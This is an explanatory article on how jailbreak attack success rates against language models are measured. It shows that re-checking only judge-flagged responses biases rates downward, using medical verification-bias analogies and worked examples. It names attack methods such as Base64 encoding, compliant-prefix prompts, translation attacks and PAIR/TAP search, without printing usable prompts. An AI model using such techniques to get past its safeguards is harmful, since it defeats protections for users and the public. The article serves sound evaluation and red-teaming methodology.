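# Re-checking only flagged jailbreaks: how one-sided verification biases measured attack success rates, and how to correct for it

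## How a jailbreak rate is measured, and where the re-check comes in

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for a nerve agent recipe or a phishing email. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. In a 2025 presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev classifies jailbreaking as misuse, in which someone deliberately circumvents restrictions set by a system's owner. Researchers also attempt jailbreaks in bulk to test how reliably models refuse. They usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that worked.

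Researchers nearly always use software to classify attacks as successes or failures, because there are thousands of responses to read. The software makes mistakes, so some teams have a stronger system or a person re-check the responses it counted as successes. This removes false alarms, but it can't recover successful attacks that the software missed, because nobody re-checks the responses it counted as failures. The published rate therefore tends to be too low.

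### From a request to a rate

A study starts from a list of harmful requests, which researchers also call goals or intents. In the notation of *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), an attack turns the request P into a new prompt. It might add an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or encode the request in Base64, a scheme for writing data as plain letters and digits. More elaborate attacks use a second language model to rephrase the request repeatedly until the target model complies. The target model produces a response R, and a judge J takes R and the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure.

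There are two ways to compute a success rate from attempts scored as ones and zeros. One is to divide the number of successful attempts by the total number of attempts. The other is to count the share of goals for which at least one attempt succeeded. The second rate rises with the number of attempts per goal, even if the attack itself is no better. If each attempt on a goal has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% after 90 attempts.

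Unequal numbers of attempts have distorted real comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two methods with reported rates of 89% and 31%, where the method with the higher rate had 392 responses per goal to pick from and the other had one. They also tried simply asking Llama 2 7B, a small open model, the same unaltered question 50 times with its output made more random. Their judge marked at least one response as a success for 83% of the goals.

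An ASR is hard to interpret without its unit, and even "attempt" needs a definition. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence study of three Anthropic models, counts attempts over a list of 7,826 intents. One family of attacks disguises each intent in six ways, so each intent counts six times in the denominator. Another runs a branching search with many prompts against each intent, and the whole search counts once. The arithmetic is simplest per attempt, because each attempt has one final response and one verdict.

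### What counts as success

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge, J, from a second function, s, which correctly labels each response under the study's definition of success. Researchers rarely have access to s, so they run J and hope it comes close. The true rate is the share of attempts that succeed according to s, which means it exists only relative to a stated definition. A definition can be precise but worthless, as in their example of a rule that a response is harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus".

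*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI, counts a response as a successful jailbreak only if it gives specific, actionable guidance towards the harmful task and stays on the attacker's original goal. Where the request calls for technical depth, the response must also be detailed and consistent enough for an expert to assess its accuracy, though nobody has to confirm that it is accurate. Other definitions are looser. JailbreakRadar, one of six judging systems compared in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), gives credit for useful progress towards the request even when the content is incomplete or presented as fiction.

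Suppose a model answers a request for malware with a short story in which a character outlines half the method. That response could be a success under JailbreakRadar's criteria and a failure under FAR.AI's, even if both judges apply their criteria correctly. Studies that use these two definitions measure different things, so correcting judge errors will not make their rates match.

### The kinds of judge

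The oldest kind is a keyword rule, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list, such as "I cannot help with that". The rule takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same response, but a model can avoid every phrase on the list and still say nothing useful. Some researchers reused moderation classifiers, the filters that websites use to catch toxic text. Mu points out that these detect harmful language rather than whether a response fulfills a harmful request. They can flag a toxic rant that doesn't answer the request and miss a polite response that gives a working recipe.

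Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, names two families of judge that now decide most of the contested cases. The first is safety classifiers trained for the job. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of test requests, takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the response, then returns yes or no. The second is ordinary chat models prompted to act as graders. Some give a single overall verdict, while others follow a rubric. StrongREJECT's rubric, for instance, gives a refusal zero and otherwise rates how specific and how convincing the answer is.

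People can judge responses too, and researchers usually treat their verdicts as the correct answers, or reference labels, when assessing a machine judge. But people are slow and expensive, and they don't always agree. In FAR.AI's labelling, two annotators who independently judged the same responses reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The measured success rate can depend mostly on the choice of judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and turns the answers back into English. Over 150 pairs of request and model, a keyword rule gave a success rate of 96.0%, a trained classifier 62.7%, and a model prompted with StrongREJECT's criteria 2.7%. When they read the 50 final responses from one of the models, 31 merely translated the request back into English. The keyword rule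 counts such responses as successes because they contain no refusal. Disagreement between judges doesn't by itself establish which one is wrong, as the researchers note, but reading the responses settled those cases.

### Verdict against truth

Checking a judge properly takes reference labels on both kinds of response: those the judge flagged, meaning called successes, and those it left unflagged. Timm and colleagues did this for 600 jailbreak attempts. They published percentages, and only one set of whole numbers fits them:

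| | Truly a success | Truly a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 188 | 8 | 196 |
| Left unflagged | 58 | 346 | 404 |
| Total | 246 | 354 | 600 |

Here "truly" means according to the human labels, after the team had looked again at every case where human and judge disagreed.

The table's columns separate true successes from true failures, and each column gives one measure of the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true successes that the judge flags, here 188 of 246, or 76.4%. Specificity is the share of true failures that it leaves unflagged, here 346 of 354, or 97.7%.

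The rows give the two rates that start from the judge's verdict. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are true successes, 188 of 196, or 95.9%. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged responses that are true successes, 58 of 404, or 14.4%. Neither rate can be calculated from the other, so someone who checked only the 196 flagged responses would think the judge was excellent and have no way to learn about the 58 successes it missed.

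The raw rate is the share of all attempts that the judge flags, here 196 of 600, or 32.7%. Flags come from two sources, true successes that the judge catches and true failures that it wrongly flags, which gives the basic identity:

expected raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues state the same thing in terms of true-positive and false-positive rates. In the FAR.AI sample the true rate is 246 of 600, or 41.0%, and the identity gives 0.764 × 0.410 + 0.023 × 0.590, which is about 0.327, as it should be. (The 41% is not any model's success rate. For 400 of the 600 attempts the team deliberately balanced flagged and unflagged cases, and the sensitivity belongs to that mixture as well.)

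The second term is why researchers worry so much about false alarms. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a true rate of only 1%, the expected raw rate is about 3%, and three quarters of the flags are false. Re-checking flagged responses is therefore an obvious precaution when testing a well-defended model.

### The prostate test

Verification bias is the distortion that arises when a test's own result determines which cases get a reference label. Medicine has dealt with it for decades, and the standard example is the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level tends to rise with prostate cancer. To find out how good the test is, doctors need to know which men have cancer, and they rely on a needle biopsy to tell. But, as Cronin and Vickers (2008) explain in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, doctors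 recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above some threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. As a result, it is mostly unknown which men below the threshold have cancer.

Sending only positive cases on to the reference standard is well known to bias a test's measured accuracy. Sensitivity comes out too high, because the false negatives are never found, and specificity comes out too low (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021, in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*). The effect can be large. The 2020 study *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* used the cancers that appeared between screening rounds to estimate how many the test had missed. This correction lowered the estimated sensitivity of PSA at the 4-nanogram threshold from 86.3% to 55.4%.

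Cronin and Vickers give an invented example with an imaging test. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal scans; 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. The other 400 have normal scans; only 40 of these have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among biopsied patients alone, the scan's sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91%. But only one in ten patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so those 5 cases represent about 50. Correcting for the different biopsy rates lowers the sensitivity to 57%. If none of the 400 had had a biopsy, the uncorrected calculation would have given a sensitivity of 100%.

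The PSA example maps fairly directly onto jailbreaks. Each man tested corresponds to an attack attempt, and cancer to a true success. The PSA test with its threshold is the first judge, an automated system that gives every response an initial verdict. The biopsy is the re-check, in which a stronger judge, a panel of judges or a person gives a second verdict. Men below the threshold, who don't get a biopsy, are the unflagged responses.

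The comparison with prostate screening is imperfect. Doctors mostly want to know how accurate the test is, whereas jailbreak researchers want the equivalent of the number of men with cancer, so missed cases directly distort the rate they report. The medical data are also less complete for men who test positive. In one large American trial, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Prostate Cancer Screening (PDQ®)*, only 41% of men with a PSA above the threshold had a biopsy within a year, while a jailbreak study can re-check every flagged response. Most importantly, doctors have good reason not to biopsy men who seem healthy, because the procedure can injure them. Re-reading unflagged responses only takes time and money, so researchers can limit the work by checking a sample instead of skipping them all.

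### The one-sided re-check

A one-sided re-check covers only flagged responses. In Franco's study, for example, a fast scoring model rates each response while an attack runs, and the scores guide the attack's search and determine when it stops. A panel of five models from five vendors then re-checks every candidate success, and the attempt counts as a jailbreak if at least four classify the response as harmful. Franco's reason for using a panel is that a single automated judge over-reports success, because it rewards responses that open compliantly but deliver nothing of substance.

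The panel rejects many of the flagged attempts. It upheld only 15.5% of them for one pairing of attack and model, though it upheld 93.8% for another. Franco then calculates a confirmed rate, which is the share of all attempts that the first judge flagged and the panel upheld.

The denominator of that rate includes attempts the panel never saw. Franco's published counts for the three models total 148,980 attempts, and the panel judged 6,840 of them, fewer than one in twenty. The other 142,000 or so, including some that got no reply from the model, count as failures based on the first judge's verdict alone.

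FAR.AI's 600 labels let us test such a procedure against a known true rate. Suppose the team had re-checked only the 196 flagged responses and made no errors, although real re-checks do make them. The re-check would have removed the 8 false alarms and upheld the other 188, lowering the measured rate from 32.7% to 31.3%, slightly further from the true rate of 41.0%.

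## How to tell whether a study re-checked only its successes

Researchers have good reasons to re-check only flagged responses, and in some studies this does no harm. A reader therefore has to work out from the methods section whether a study did this and whether its conclusions depend on the responses nobody re-checked.

### Why evaluators re-check only the flags

When attacks rarely work, most flagged responses can be false alarms even if the judge is fairly accurate. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues describe in *Agentic Security* (2026) how an automated testing tool once reported many successful jailbreaks. When they read the responses, they found that most were refusals that the judge had flagged because they quoted the harmful phrase.

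They explain this with the standard formula for precision:

precision = (sensitivity × true rate) / (sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

A judge's false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) is the share of failed attempts that it flags as successes. Noumi and colleagues assume a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3 for simple pattern-matching judges. Suppose 5% of 1,000 attempts truly succeed. Such a judge would flag 45 of the 50 successes and 285 of the 950 failures, so only 45 of its 330 flags would be correct, a precision of about 14%. If half of the attempts succeeded, its precision would be 75%.

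Now suppose a second judge re-checks the 330 flags. Its sensitivity is 0.85, its false-alarm rate is 0.1, and its errors are unrelated to the first judge's. It upholds about 38 of the 45 successes and rejects about 256 of the 285 false alarms. Precision rises to 57%, and the measured rate falls from 33% to 6.7%, much closer to the true 5%.

Running the same second judge on the other 670 responses would make the count of successes less accurate if the researchers simply added up its verdicts. It would recover about 4 of the 5 missed successes but add about 66 false alarms. The numbers are hypothetical, but they show why someone with an imperfect second judge might sensibly choose not to re-check the unflagged responses.

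Cost is another reason to re-check only flagged attempts. Noumi and colleagues say human review is the largest expense in their kind of testing, so they want people to read as few false alarms as possible. In Franco's study of Anthropic models, a five-model panel gave about 34,000 verdicts on 6,840 flagged attempts. Reviewing all 148,980 attempts would have taken up to 745,000 verdicts.

Researchers also tend to notice false alarms more than missed successes. Mu treats false alarms as especially important because each one turns a failed attack into a reported success. A missed success lowers the reported rate by as much as a false alarm raises it, but nobody finds it by reading through the reported successes.

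In two-stage testing, the first stage must miss nothing, even if it raises many false alarms. Only then can testers safely set aside everything it clears and use the second stage to check the cases it flags. The computer security specialist Dan Geer (2007) described this condition in a mailing-list post, *Re: Debugging the false alarm problem*, using the screening of donated blood for HIV as the example.

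Jailbreak judges often fail that condition. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses. A human annotator had labelled 48 of the responses as successes, and each judge missed between 3 and 35 of them. FAR.AI's judge, which missed 23.6% of true successes, flags a response only if three separate scores all pass their thresholds. This rule helps avoid false alarms, but it makes the judge a poor first stage because it misses any success that falls short on even one score.

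### A scorer followed by a panel

Franco's study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, clearly describes both stages. A scorer runs during the attack, using a rubric modelled on HarmBench's. A five-member panel, which includes GPT-6 Astra Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, then re-checks the attempts the scorer flagged, and four members must agree before an attempt counts.

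Franco reports what share of the flags survived in eight campaigns, each pairing one model with one attack method. PAIR, TAP and PAP are the names of the methods. The flagged shares below come from dividing the published confirmed rates by the survival shares:

| Model | Attack | Attempts | Flagged by the scorer | Flags upheld by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | PAIR | 4,346 | about 49% | 15.5% |
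| Opus 4.8 | TAP | 7,826 | about 16% | 54.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | PAP | 7,826 | about 5% | 55.2% |
| Fable 5 | PAIR | 3,766 | about 16% | 29.6% |
| Fable 5 | TAP | 7,826 | about 8% | 59.9% |
| Fable 5 | PAP | 7,826 | about 0.8% | 54.1% |
| Fable 5.1 | TAP | 7,826 | about 9% | 93.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | PAP | 7,826 | about 11% | 71.8% |

In the campaigns at the two extremes, the scorer flagged about 49% of attempts (PAIR against Opus 4.8) and about 9% (TAP against Fable 5.1). After the panel's re-check, the rates were 7.7% and 8.8%. The fivefold difference between the raw rates came almost entirely from false alarms.

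Franco summarises the panel as rejecting between a quarter and five-sixths of flags, but it rejected only about 6% in the TAP campaign against Fable 5.1. Unusually, the model that wrote the attacks in that campaign also rated the responses. The share of its flags that survived the panel, 93.8%, measures only precision (as judged by the panel), so it isn't enough to show that the scorer was better. A scorer that flagged only the most blatant successes would also have a high survival share, and it could miss many others.

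"The panel filters precision, not recall," Franco writes in the limitations section, so the reported rates are lower bounds. Franco also acknowledges that nobody has audited the absolute rates by hand at scale.

In a small manual reading of confirmed jailbreaks, roughly a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker wanted anyway. Franco warns that anyone who reads only the opening of such a response will misjudge it. The scorer flagged these cases, but if it sometimes put too much weight on the opening, it would have left similar jailbreaks unflagged.

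The scorer can also lower the rate because it controls when an attack stops. The panel rejected about 1,800 flagged PAIR attempts against Opus 4.8. Where a false alarm ended the search early, the attack lost its remaining tries and the attempt was recorded as a failure. No later re-check can recover the responses those tries might have produced. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such stopping rules change which responses a study generates, and they recommend using one judge to guide the attack and a different one to evaluate it. Franco's panel is separate from the scorer, but it could only evaluate the responses generated before the scorer stopped each attack.

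### Trusting refusals and re-grading compliance

Failure-First, a project that tests language models with adversarial prompts, uses a simpler pipeline. Keyword and formatting rules first label each response, mainly as "compliance" or "refusal". The team found that a language model's verdicts matched 95% of the refusal labels but only 12% of the compliance labels. The pipeline therefore accepts refusal labels automatically and sends responses labeled "compliance" to a small grading model, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B. The team reports that this re-check lowered the measured attack success rate on 1,154 responses from 36.2% to 15.9%.

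Those figures can't all describe the same data. If the rules flagged 36.2% of responses and the grader upheld 12% of the flags, the confirmed rate would be about 4.3%. For that rate to be 15.9%, the grader would have to uphold 44% of the flags. The team also reports compliance as 29.2% of the re-graded labels, which matches neither 12% nor 44%. The direction of the change is believable, since keyword rules raise many false alarms, but the claimed 2.3-fold overcount isn't reliable enough to correct other studies' results.

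The project's other reports don't resolve this. *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (Wedd, 2026) gives a confirmation rate of 20.1%. A Failure-First comparison of 4,875 responses with both kinds of label gives 32.7%, counting partial compliance as success. The 32.7% includes, as unconfirmed, 585 flagged responses for which the grader returned an error or that it found impossible to grade. Excluding them would raise the rate to 38.5%.

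Even when 95% of refusal labels are confirmed, accepting all of them can understate the attack success rate. About 736 of the 1,154 responses were unflagged, and 5% of those is 37 responses. If all 37 were successes, they would add 3.2 percentage points to a rate of 15.9%. In the larger comparison, which was not a random sample, graders found that 69 of the 1,024 responses labeled as refusals (6.7%) were successes.

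For some models the problem is much worse. In one set of experiments, the attack success rate against Claude was 4% under the keyword rules and 30% under the grading model. The rules had treated many responses as refusals when, according to the grader, they contained some of the harmful content. Wedd's report lists what appears to be the same result, 30.4% of only 23 responses, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. But the pipeline as described could not have found any such gap, because re-grading only the flagged responses can lower the 4% rate but can't raise it.

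The grader's accuracy is also uncertain. The team estimates that it gets 10% to 20% of long responses wrong, and when they described the pipeline they had not calibrated it against human labels across the full set. Another Failure-First report mentions 76 human-labelled responses from four models, on which the project's automated classifier agreed with people 84.2% of the time. That is some evidence, but 76 responses are too few to tell how the errors differ between models or between flagged and unflagged responses.

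Even the project's advice to others is one-sided. The team recommends checking a random sample of 50 to 100 compliance labels, and elsewhere suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the confirmation rate, which would reduce 60% to about 19.6%. This calculation removes false alarms but assumes that the first judge missed no successful jailbreaks.

### When the design is good enough

One real success is enough to prove that a weakness exists. A developer who wants to know whether a model will ever write working ransomware can re-check only the flagged responses, find a genuine case and start fixing the problem. The unflagged responses might contain more cases, but the weakness would still be real. Nguyen and colleagues likewise note that a successful example demonstrates a vulnerability without establishing how consistently the attack works.

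A one-sided re-check can also support a lower bound on the attack success rate, provided it makes few false confirmations. Otherwise, the confirmed rate can exceed the true rate. In the hypothetical example from Noumi and colleagues, the rate after the second judge was 6.7%, above the true rate of 5%, because the surviving false alarms outnumbered the successes that the two judges had missed between them.

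Authors also have to treat the number as a lower bound throughout the paper. Franco does so in the limitations section, but also charts each model's "robustness" as 100% minus the success rate, which makes the robustness figure an upper bound. A confirmed rate of 3% would support the claim that at least 3% of attempts succeeded, but not that the model resisted the other 97%.

In the remaining case, Geer's, the first judge misses almost nothing. Researchers can only know this by checking unflagged responses. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, audited equal numbers of apparent successes and failures. Every error found was a false alarm, though the researchers caution that this doesn't imply zero misses overall. Success in that study meant an observable effect in the record of the agent's actions, which may be easier to judge than whether a text is harmful enough.

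The same kind of check had the opposite result in *AgentRedBench* (2026), another study of agents. A second model, GPT-5.4, re-scored 178 attempts, of which the first judge had labeled 92 at least partly successful and 86 failures. It lowered 3 of the 92 to failures and raised 11 of the 86 to partial successes. Re-checking everything therefore raised the success count from 92 to 100, whereas re-checking only the flagged attempts would have lowered it to 89. GPT-5.4 could be wrong about some of the 11, but a one-sided design would not have re-checked any of them.

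### Questions to put to a methods section

Medical reviewers use a checklist called QUADAS-2 to judge whether a study of a diagnostic test is likely to be biased. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging for Diagnosis of Mandibular Involvement*, a review of scans for cancers that may have spread to the jaw, used it to check whether all patients received a reference standard, whether the person reading that standard knew the test result, and whether the analysis included every patient. These questions apply to jailbreak studies with little change.

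A re-check is one-sided if only the responses flagged as successes got a second verdict. Phrases such as "we manually verified all successful jailbreaks" or "every apparent success" describe this kind of re-check. Wan and colleagues found human annotation in 13 of 76 papers on testing models for harmful outputs, but a paper can use human annotators and still show them only the flagged responses. If the number of responses re-checked equals the number flagged, nobody re-checked the rest. Another sign is that the study reports what share of flags the re-check upheld but gives no figure for missed successes.

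Researchers can't estimate a rate from a handful of unflagged responses picked because they looked interesting. If they re-check only a sample, they should draw it at random within the flagged and the unflagged responses and report how many they drew from each. Timm and colleagues did this for FAR.AI's labels. For two models that attackers often broke, they drew 400 attempts balanced between flagged and unflagged. For two that attackers rarely broke, they took 100 random attempts each.

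Did the reviewers know the first verdict? FAR.AI's team relabelled every case where the judge and the human disagreed, without showing the labeller the earlier verdicts. In a one-sided re-check, hiding the verdict achieves little if the human reviewers know the design, because they know that every response they see was flagged. Mixing in unflagged responses solves this. Many papers don't report whether the reviewers knew the first verdict. In *Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2*, human reviewers and four chatbots applied the medical checklist to published studies. For one study, the human reviewers and all four chatbots answered "unclear" to the equivalent question.

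A study's success rate depends on its denominator, which could be all attempts, all goals, the attempts that drew a reply, or only the responses that someone re-checked. In Franco's study, Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the TAP and PAP attempts. Confirmed successes under TAP made up 5.0% of all attempts but 9.7% of those it answered. Noumi and colleagues found a related problem in testing software, which often records an attempt as a failure when the judge crashed or the provider blocked the response. They suspect that the attack was working in a disproportionate share of these attempts, and they recommend counting them separately as "unscoreable".

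## Working out the direction and size of the bias

The direction and size of the bias are easy to calculate if we assume the re-check is always right. Real re-checks make mistakes, but this assumption isolates the error that comes from not re-checking the unflagged responses.

### What the confirmed rate measures

The expected raw rate has two parts. True successes that the judge flags contribute sensitivity × true rate, and false alarms contribute (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). A perfect re-check upholds all of the first part and rejects all of the second, which leaves

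confirmed rate = sensitivity × true rate

Sensitivity can't be greater than 1, so the confirmed rate can't exceed the true rate. This holds in every sample, not just on average, because the confirmed successes are a subset of the true ones. Specificity no longer appears in the formula, so a judge that raises many false alarms adds work to the re-check but doesn't change the confirmed rate.

Some surveys of fetal alcohol spectrum disorder use the same design. They fully assess only the children picked out by a first screening. The review *Fetal Alcohol Spectrum Disorder Prevalence Studies in School Settings* points out that they tend to count all the other children as not having the disorder. If the screening misses any children who have it, the estimated prevalence is too low.

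Take 1,000 responses, of which 100 are true successes, and a first judge with a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.95:

| | Truly a success | Truly a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 65 | 45 | 110 |
| Left unflagged | 35 | 855 | 890 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true rate is 10% and the raw rate is 11.0%. The re-check removes the 45 false alarms and leaves 65 confirmed successes, a rate of 6.5%. The measured rate therefore goes from one percentage point above the true rate to 3.5 points below it, even though the re-check judged every response it checked correctly.

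A sensitivity of 0.65 is realistic. Gao compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses, and one of them, the small chat model Phi-3.5-mini, had a sensitivity of 0.648.

### Multiplying by precision gives the same answer

Failure-First suggests multiplying the raw rate by the judge's precision. This takes less reading than checking every flag, because researchers can estimate precision from a sample of the flags. In the example, precision is 65 out of 110, or 59.1%, and 11.0% × 0.591 is 6.5%, the same as the confirmed rate.

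Gao recommends this correction for a judge that flags too much, and says it doesn't fix low sensitivity. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, used a version of the correction and described their corrected rates as "a conservative lower bound" because they ignored missed successes.

The correction can also affect what a study concludes about judges. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels, all for responses that an automated judge had already flagged. They explain that most attack attempts fail, so labelling unflagged responses would have used up their budget on obvious refusals. They then multiplied success rates by precision and concluded that reported rates are often severely inflated. Multiplying by precision can only lower a rate, so this calculation could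 not have revealed a judge that understated success. The researchers may well be right about the attacks they tested, and they acknowledge that missed successes can make a model look robust.

### When removing false alarms makes the rate less accurate

The raw rate in the example was close to the true rate because the judge's 45 false alarms nearly cancelled its 35 misses (true successes it didn't flag). The re-check removed the false alarms but not the misses, so the re-checked rate was too low.

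In general, the raw count of successes is off by false alarms minus misses, and the confirmed count is too low by the number of misses. The re-check makes the count less accurate when the raw error is the smaller of the two, ignoring signs:

|false alarms − misses| < misses

This is true whenever there is at least one false alarm but fewer than twice as many false alarms as misses. The example meets this condition, with 45 false alarms and 35 misses. When there are exactly twice as many false alarms as misses, the raw count is too high by the same amount that the confirmed count is too low. When there are more than twice as many, the re-check brings the count closer to the true number.

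The balance depends on the true rate as well as the judge, since a judge has more chances to raise false alarms when most attacks fail. The next table keeps sensitivity at 0.65 and specificity at 0.95 and changes only the true rate:

| True rate | Raw rate | Confirmed rate | Closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.2% | 1.3% | Confirmed |
| 5% | 8.0% | 3.25% | Confirmed |
| 10% | 11.0% | 6.5% | Raw |
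| 20% | 17.0% | 13.0% | Raw |
| 40% | 29.0% | 26.0% | Raw |

The confirmed rate is always 35% below the true rate in relative terms, so in percentage points the shortfall grows as the model gets easier to break. The raw rate's error changes sign. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the true rate at which this happens:

(1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

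Below this value the raw rate is too high on average, and above it the raw rate is too low. For the judge in the example it is 0.05 / 0.40, or 12.5%. The point at which the re-check stops helping comes earlier. Setting false alarms equal to twice the misses and solving for the true rate gives

(1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + 2 × (1 − sensitivity)]

which is 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. So with this judge, a re-check of flagged responses improves the estimate for a model that attackers break 2% of the time and worsens it for one that they break 10% of the time.

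Raw rates are still unreliable, because a rate that happens to be accurate for one model can be three times too high for another with the same judge, as the first row of the table shows. If the re-check is reliable, a confirmed rate at least errs in a known direction.

### The condition in real data

Near-cancellation has occurred in medicine. *The impact of imperfect screening tools on measuring the prevalence of epilepsy* (Sahlu, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) analysed a survey of 4,768 people in Burkina Faso. A questionnaire screened everyone for epilepsy and for severe chronic headaches that were getting worse. Physicians then examined 609 of the 669 people who screened positive for either condition, but only 231 of the 4,099 who screened negative.

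The questionnaire alone put the prevalence of these headaches at 7.0%. Counting only the cases that physicians confirmed reduced it to 3.4%. When the researchers used a statistical model to allow for missed cases, they got 6.0% or 6.7%, depending on their starting assumptions, so the questionnaire's original figure was nearly right.

The result for epilepsy was less clear. The questionnaire gave 11.2%, confirmed cases gave 3.5%, and the model's estimates ranged from 5.6% to 7.9%. Confirmation brought the figure closer to the truth if 5.6% is correct, but moved it further away if 7.9% is. The researchers could not tell which because they had examined so few people who screened negative.

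In Gao's jailbreak data, re-checking only the flagged responses would make one judge's measured success rate more accurate and another's less accurate. The published precision and recall imply that 270 of the 596 responses, or 45.3%, were true successes. HarmBench's classifier raised about 52 false alarms and missed about 7 successes, so a perfect re-check of its flags would have lowered its measured rate from 52.9% to 44.1%, much closer to the true rate. Phi-3.5-mini raised about 41 false alarms and missed about 95 successes, so the same re-check would have lowered a rate that was already too low, from 36.2% to 29.4%.

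The gap was larger in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined jailbreak defences. An annotator who had not seen the automated verdicts labelled 618 responses and counted 494 as successes. The automated grader had counted 402, and the annotator agreed with 342 of those. Re-checking only the flagged responses would have lowered the measured success rate from 65.0% to 55.3%, whereas the annotator's labels for all 618 responses put it at 79.9%. However, the automated grader had contradicted itself or abstained on 538 of the 618, so these percentages don't describe the study's responses as a whole. They also depend on one person's judgement of difficult cases.

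Re-checking only flagged responses shows how many flags were false alarms, but not how many successes went unflagged. If the unflagged successes number more than half the rejected flags, the re-check moves the measured success rate further from the true rate. In the 1,000-response example, this would take at least 23 successes among the 890 unflagged responses, or about 2.6%.

If we assume the panel in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* was always right, the same calculation gives very different answers for two of the paper's campaigns. In the TAP campaign against Fable 5.1, the panel rejected about 45 flags, so the raw count was closer to the truth if the scorer missed at least 23 successes among roughly 7,100 unflagged attempts, or about one in 300. In the PAIR campaign against Opus 4.8, the panel rejected about 1,800 flags, so the raw count was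 closer only if the scorer missed successes in at least 41% of the unflagged attempts. The panel almost certainly improved the PAIR count, but we can't tell whether it improved the TAP count without checking some of the unflagged attempts.

### Re-checking only the unflagged responses

A team worried about missed jailbreaks might do the reverse, accepting every flag and re-checking only the responses that the judge left unflagged. A perfect re-check then recovers all the misses but leaves every false alarm in the count:

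measured rate = true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The measured rate can't be lower than the true rate. In the example, the team would add the 35 misses to the 110 flags and report 14.5%. The judge's sensitivity no longer affects the result, because the re-check finds whatever the judge missed.

Re-checking only the unflagged responses makes the count less accurate when there is at least one miss but fewer than twice as many misses as false alarms. The example meets this condition, with 35 misses and 45 false alarms, so this re-check also makes the estimate worse. Both kinds of one-sided re-check do harm whenever neither type of error is at least twice as common as the other. In the example, re-checking both flagged and unflagged responses gives exactly 10%.

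In *AgentRedBench*, re-checking both flagged and unflagged attempts gave 100 successes. Re-checking only the flagged attempts would have given 89, and re-checking only the unflagged attempts would have given 103. The second shortcut would have been more accurate because it would have left in only 3 false alarms, while the first would have missed 11 successes.

### Attacks that stop at the first flag

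The analysis so far assumes that the responses were fixed before anyone judged them. Many attacks, including those in Franco's PAIR campaigns, try the same goal repeatedly and stop as soon as the judge flags a response, so a false alarm ends the attack before it can use its remaining tries. A worked example shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose an attack has up to 20 independent attempts at each goal. Each attempt has a 5% chance of being a true success, which the judge always flags, and a 5% chance of being a failure that the judge flags by mistake. In the other 90% of cases, the attempt fails, the judge doesn't flag it, and the search continues.

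If nothing interrupted the search, the share of goals with at least one true success would be

1 − 0.95^20 = 1 − 0.358 = 0.642, or 64%

With stopping, the share of goals that get a flag at some point is

1 − 0.90^20 = 1 − 0.122 = 0.878, or 88%

True successes and false alarms are equally likely on each attempt, so half of these first flags are genuine. After a perfect re-check, the confirmed rate is

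0.5 × 0.878 = 0.439, or 44%

Out of 1,000 goals, the re-check would confirm about 439 as successes and reject another 439. The attack would have succeeded on about 200 of the rejected goals if it had continued. Checking the unflagged responses would not have recovered these 200 successes, because the judge missed no successes in this example and the attack stopped before producing them.

The general formula shows what happens with a larger budget. Let t be the chance that an attempt produces a true success that the judge flags, f the chance that it produces a false alarm, and K the maximum number of attempts:

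confirmed rate per goal = t / (t + f) × [1 − (1 − t − f)^K]

As K grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1 and the confirmed rate approaches t / (t + f), the precision of the flags. With unlimited attempts, attacks would eventually succeed on every goal in the example, but the confirmed rate would never exceed 50%. A model with a 1% chance of true success and a 1% chance of a false alarm per attempt is one-fifth as likely to be broken on any one attempt, but its confirmed rate would approach the same 50%, because with a large enough budget the rate mostly reflects the judge.

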